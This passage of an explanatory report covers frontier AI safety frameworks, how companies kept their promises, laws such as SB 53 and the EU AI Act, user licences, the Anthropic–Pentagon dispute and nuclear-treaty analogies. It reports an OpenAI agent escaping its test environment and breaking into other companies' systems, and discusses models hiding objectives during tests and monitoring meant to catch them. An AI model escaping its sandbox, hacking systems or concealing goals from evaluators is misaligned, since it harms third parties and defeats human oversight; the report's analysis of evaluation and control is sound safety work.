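AI companies also set conditions on themselves, through their frontier safety frameworks. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed. A company that publishes a framework usually also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite its promises.

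### How a framework works

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. The company tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must strengthen its safeguards against misuse and its security against theft of the weights. An executive or committee then decides whether these protections are good enough and whether to go ahead.

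A company could put numbers on both halves of the rule, for example by promising that once a model scores 60% on a test of expert virology, its filters will block at least 99% of dangerous requests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend such pairs, but found that companies mostly rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

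Test results are often inconclusive too. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial with real participants takes so long that stronger models are available before it ends. Anthropic therefore applies the stricter safeguards whenever it is unsure.

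### From test result to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole process in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

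On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

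On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not to write exploits. A group of testers got the advanced capabilities first.

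The whole process took 27 days. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that standard in August while some work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI kept its promise if the duty to halt began when it formally classified the model. If the duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, whether it kept its promise depends on how complete the standard was while that work continued, which only OpenAI knows. OpenAI also paused because one of its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into other companies' systems.

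### Three current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company said in August that it would revise it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes DeepMind's approval process and its caveat about other companies.

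| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels that trigger earlier action |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, whom a board committee can overrule | An internal body that reviews a written safety case |
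| If rivals do less | Keeps its present protections, but does not promise the strictest ones alone | May relax its requirements | Warns that its security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it change its safeguards only after another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

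Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trust is an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors.

These clauses address a real problem, because a company that holds back alone may only lose its customers to a less careful competitor. But if five companies had similar models, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger, because the other four would remain. All five would then go ahead, even if none would have accepted the combined risk acting alone. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

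### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0.

Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must do at least as well. Neither promise applies if a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider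 pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic sets a high bar for calling a model "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply effective training by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

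Anthropic said it made the change partly because, if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act, and that some of the strictest measures may be impossible for one company. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security for model weights on a five-level scale and considers the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, currently unachievable. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

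The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could have forced the company to stop. Under version 3, Anthropic can report that the risk is high and still release the model. Williams and Freund think such a report would attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice.

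Critics objected to Anthropic's removal of the earlier promise and to how the company had presented that promise. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had basically given up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One person replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

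The promise had never bound Anthropic completely. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that dropping the promise openly was better than Anthropic's other options, which were to keep it and fall behind or to keep it and use the exception. That is a good defence of the 2026 decision, but it does not excuse letting people believe for two years that the promise was firmer than it was.

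The new policy also adds obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. It has kept revising the details, loosening some requirements and tightening others. Version 3.0 gave the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

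### How well have companies kept their promises?

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none.

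In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

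| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores involve judgement and predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They also measure what a company has written down, so it could score well and then ignore its own framework.

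Individual cases give some evidence of conduct.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic would strengthen safeguards as its models approached a biological weapons threshold | It did so in May 2025, but in the same month excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop |
| Anthropic would report on the risk of sabotage by models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5 | It published a report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
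| Anthropic would test its models every three months | It finished one round three days late in 2024, then changed the interval to six months |
| Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | It withdrew the promise before having to act on it |
| OpenAI would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to research on controlling superhuman AI | The team never received it, Fortune reported in 2024 |

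Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's lapses comes from Anthropic itself. In its review, Anthropic reported that some tests were late, which mattered little. More seriously, it admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less dangerous than it is, though Anthropic thought the omission probably made little difference.

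Both companies seem to have kept promises to publish something or add a safeguard more reliably than promises that would have required them to give up a large share of their computing power or their competitive position. Five cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the main evidence against it is OpenAI's pause in August, which delayed the company's most valuable work.

### What outsiders can check

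Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic has published a risk report, but not whether the report is right. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge it. Anthropic also promises to hire someone about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were sound.

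The investigation of OpenAI's escaped agent shows how little access outsiders may get even after something has gone wrong. The agent used two OpenAI models to leave its test environment and break into several companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

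*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some view of the internal workings, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
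| AL3 | Full view of the internal workings, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

With more access, evaluators can find abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways to get past safeguards. Evaluators also need time. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, while the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss take more than 20 working days.

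Deeper access matters most for claims about what a model might be hiding. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of behaviour can establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one. Using an ability once is enough to show that a model has it, but no test result can show in the same way that a model lacks a motive.

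Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective passes half the time, a pass reduces the chance from 10% to about 5%. If such a model always recognises the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 10% however many times it passes. The value of the test therefore depends on how well the model can hide its objective, which the evaluator does not know.

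Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. They cite probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe caught 95% of hidden objectives with the same false alarm rate, a clean result would reduce the 10% chance of one to about 0.6%. But researchers train probes on known examples of deception, and a real hidden objective may look different. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods cannot yet close the gap alone.

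Developers can't prove what a model's motives are, but they may not need to. They can assume the model's motives are bad and show that their controls would stop it from doing serious damage. Evaluators can test a monitoring system by having people or models attempt forbidden actions and counting how many it catches. This approach works only if the monitoring covers every place where the model can act, and before the July escape OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing in which its models used tools. It also becomes less reliable if a model can find attacks the testers never thought of.

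More practically, Goyal and colleagues suggest that evaluators may not need complete access. In experiments on four open-weight language models, letting a probe read a single internal layer gave most of the improvement in detecting lies, and reading more layers added little. More access did not always help the probe detect kinds of lies it had not seen in training. A developer could therefore allow a useful check without giving full access, though the result comes from lies that researchers already knew how to label.

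### Which promises are law?

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties for the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
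| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual sales of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Developers can show they comply with the EU Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think this word could cover all three of their access levels, so a company and a regulator may disagree about how much access the code requires.

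California makes a company's own promises enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider". If a company says only that it may consider a pause, it can hardly break its word by not pausing. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification.

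Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document for regulators, separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover the Californian and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators would therefore probably find the compliance documents easier to enforce than the more ambitious promises in the voluntary ones, although California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

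SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agent that broke in was taking part in an evaluation. Seth and Sankarapu point out that SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside safety assessments and a means of shutting models down, neither of which is in SB 53.

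The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would bring back outside assessment at the national level. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to Obernolte's office. It would make safety frameworks mandatory, provide for independent checks and give the government enforcement powers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as better than an earlier draft. In September the bill was still before the House committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

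## What holds users to the conditions once they have access?

A developer that sets conditions for its users mostly has to enforce them itself, under a contract it wrote, whereas regulators can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

### From a warning to a prosecution

A company that suspects misuse can start by asking for an explanation. Under the terms of its biology programme, OpenAI can demand further documents or assurances before it lets a member continue. A company can also go further and narrow access, for example by moving a testing firm down to a tier that does not cover writing exploits. The next step is to withdraw access, and OpenAI may give no refund. OpenAI also treats false information on the application form, or a failure to report a change, as a material breach of the customer's main agreement. A laboratory that filled in the form carelessly could therefore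 also lose its ordinary access.

Members cannot count on a company to take these steps in order. Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, even without a breach. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, and treats continued use as acceptance.

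Companies have good reason for this discretion, since having to give a week's notice before cutting off access would leave an attacker time to finish. But an honest member cannot look up which conduct will end its access, and OpenAI's biology terms give it no right to a hearing before that happens.

A company can also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove its own loss, which is difficult when the misuse harmed somebody else. OpenAI's terms address this with an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If someone uses a laboratory's credentials in breach of the terms and a victim wins damages from OpenAI, the laboratory has to repay OpenAI for the damages and reasonable legal fees. That gives the laboratory a strong reason to supervise its staff. But an indemnity is worth little if the party that owes it has no money or has disappeared.

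Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties, but breaking a company's terms is often not a crime in itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken the federal hacking law, because he had the right to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an approved tester who asks a model how to attack an unauthorised target probably commits no hacking offence against the AI company. The tester commits the offence by breaking into the target. Police then have to find the tester, and the AI company can help mainly by handing over its logs.

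### When does breaking the terms pay?

Let G be what a user gains by breaking the terms, L what the user loses if caught, and p the chance of getting caught. For a user who cares only about money, breaking the terms does not pay if p × L is greater than G.

Suppose a testing firm earns $200,000 a year from its access and expects to keep that access for five years. If the firm accepts $40,000 from a client to attack a system the client does not own, it could lose $1 million in future income. A criminal who plans to extort $500,000 from a company, by contrast, can replace a lost account for $1,000. These figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact size.

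| | Testing firm | Attacker who needs access once |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach (G) | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss if the AI company withdraws access (L) | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Chance of detection that would deter | Above 4% | None, even 100% is too low |

The threat of losing access deters users in proportion to how much they want to keep it. The firm would therefore turn the job down even if the AI company caught only one breach in twenty. Certain detection wouldn't stop the attacker, because the account will have served its purpose by the time it closes.

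Without a bond or some other penalty, only criminal law can deter the attacker. If prison were as bad as losing $5 million, the chance of conviction would have to be above 10% to deter them. The chance is likely to be far lower for an extortionist in a country that does not extradite its citizens.

Monitoring can still protect the victims. If the AI company interrupts 90% of such attacks before they succeed, the attacker's expected takings fall to $50,000, which is still fifty times the price of an account, so the attacker keeps trying. Against this kind of user, a company gains more from detecting misuse quickly than from punishing it severely.

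A dishonest employee of an honest firm has incentives closer to the attacker's than to the firm's, because the employee may lose a job but the firm loses the $1 million of future access.

### Licences for downloaded models

A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Users who break the conditions are therefore unlikely to be caught and lose little if they are, so the conditions depend almost entirely on a licence.

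Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone use, change and share a model for any purpose not on a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list on the next user. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under RAIL terms in 2022. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids, among other things, using it to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The licence also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, though the developers had no practical way of doing that on other people's computers.

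Meta's licence for its Llama models has a similar list, which includes military use and espionage. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. Meta can enforce that condition more easily than the others because such companies are few, easy to find and worth suing.

Developers have adopted these licences widely. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories carried responsible AI licences by the end of 2023, and Meta counted a billion Llama downloads by March 2025. Neither figure measures how many users comply with the conditions. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said this use broke its rules, but it could not take the model back.

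No court is known to have enforced a use restriction from either kind of licence. The nearest precedent is probably *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which an American appeals court held that a programmer who released free model-railway software could enforce its licence through copyright law. That case concerned duties such as crediting the author rather than restrictions on use. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers model weights at all, since training produces them and no human writes them. If copyright doesn't cover them, a developer has only contract law, which may not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never accepted the licence.

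Users who dislike the restrictions can also choose another model. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such list.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military uses copies of Claude that run on systems outside Anthropic's control, so Anthropic had to rely on a contract there too. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts of the dispute that followed, nearly all of them undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

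American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI kill without a human decision. The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

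Anthropic could neither verify that the department kept to the limits nor enforce them. It could not read the department's prompts. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. Once the department or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email for three months with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5pm on the 27th. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or might instead treat it as essential to national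 security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and excluded the company from work on national security systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

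### Each side's case

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party that might disable or alter it during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted a say in operational decisions, had attacked the department through the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that its terms allowed. He later said the complaint about operational decisions referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had said the department could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

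The complaint about operational decisions has some force, because a commander would not want to call a supplier during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, argues that a supplier is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

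Anthropic replied that it knew how its models fail. It did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it thought AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written to address. It said it did not want to second-guess military operations, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court it argued that the government was punishing it for stating these views publicly.

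The department had a strong case for buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker case for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur. By the summer the government had accepted that Anthropic had no back door into installed models, and that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and the evidence for that was largely Anthropic's public criticism. The department's own conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close". In April, according to news reports that the judge cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos.

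The facts that prevented Anthropic from enforcing its limits also showed that it could not sabotage the model, which helped it in this court.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
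| Law the department used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: temporarily blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Government's appeal against the March ruling still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; case still open in November |

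Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond, and misused the procurement law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. She set aside the designation under that law, the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and other agencies' steps to carry out Trump's order.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job. In April the court had called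 the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Under these rulings, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the government cannot enforce the wider bans. Contractors may avoid Anthropic anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

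Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

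### Binding a stronger customer

Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its limits on the department, by the test p × L > G. It had little chance of detecting a breach, and the most it could do in response was stop supplying new models. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. The department could do far more damage to Anthropic in return. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

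Even so, the department worked hard to remove two clauses that Anthropic could not enforce, presumably because it expected them to have some effect. Officials and contractors often follow written terms even when no one is watching, and a breach could become public through a leak or a lawsuit. A contract can restrain a powerful customer that cares about keeping its word, but such a customer may refuse to sign.

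Anthropic's refusal limited the department's use of Claude but not its use of other suppliers' models. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A supplier acting alone can keep its product out of uses it objects to, at some loss to itself. Preventing those uses altogether would require either every capable supplier to refuse or a law that binds the department whichever model it buys.

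Congress has considered a more limited step. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before it in July would stop the department from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That would make it safer for a supplier to refuse such terms, but the department could still buy the same capability from a company that accepted them.

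## Can countries trade access for safety obligations?

Governments were trading access for obligations long before anyone proposed it for AI. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some researchers want to offer countries access to AI chips, models or markets on similar terms.

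### The nuclear bargain

The treaty has 191 parties, according to Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). It treats five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A few short articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) set out the exchange.

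| Article | Whom it binds | Duty or right |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five weapon states | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help other countries make them |
| II | All other parties | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other parties; exporters | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material; exporters may supply other countries only under inspection |
| IV | All parties | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and share in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge |
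| VI | All parties | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament |
| X | All parties | May leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests |

The applicants' duties are much more specific than the grantors'. Article III covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor. The treaty also provides no inspectors to check progress on disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without consensus after disputes over issues including Iran and the Middle East. The conference's president called this third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

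### How inspectors check it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under a system called safeguards, which works much like an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the stocks and compare them with records of what came in and went out. Between visits, seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved material.

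Measurements are never exact, which matters at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year from used fuel and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, so inspectors can't rely on accounting alone.

A bigger weakness was that the audit covered only what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Annual IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared sites had missed it almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The IAEA concluded from its experience in Iraq and North Korea that its safeguards had worked well for declared material but were poorly suited to finding anything else.

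The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's members adopted in 1997, gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more places, so that they can look for activities the country hasn't declared. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 countries. Joining is voluntary, so a country with a secret plant can refuse. But refusal is only weak evidence of guilt. Brazil has declined to join, and it already accepts inspections by the IAEA and a joint agency with Argentina.

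### Has peaceful help spread the bomb?

Much of the knowledge and equipment needed for nuclear energy is also useful for weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether sharing them spread nuclear weapons, using more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

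Suppliers often had motives unrelated to the recipient's trustworthiness. Fuhrmann argues in a later book, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, that governments use nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil. His cases include American aid to Iran before 1979 and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research links the spread of weapons to sensitive assistance, such as help with making bomb material. If such assistance is the main danger, suppliers can share reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

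Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link for nuclear power. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, began or inherited power reactors without pursuing weapons. Miller also lists 17 countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards:

- seven had no nuclear energy programme while they did so;
- five began building power reactors only after starting a weapons programme;
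- five began building power reactors first, but only Argentina had one running by then, and historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

The result depends partly on whether reactors under construction count. Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme in a given year than countries without one. Countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to start one in a given year as countries with neither, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when Miller controlled for other differences between countries.

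Miller suggests that nuclear energy programmes might restrain governments from seeking weapons because they attract foreign intelligence agencies' attention and make sanctions more damaging. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated power reactors but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type, so most depended on imports that suppliers could stop. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better to avoid the civilian bargain and build in secret, as Israel did.

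Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a reactor. These countries could have gained trained physicists without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government already interested in nuclear weapons has a reason to ask for civilian help. A grantor can most safely conclude that it gains more influence by providing supplies the recipient continues to need than by providing knowledge the recipient can keep.

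### North Korea, Iran and India

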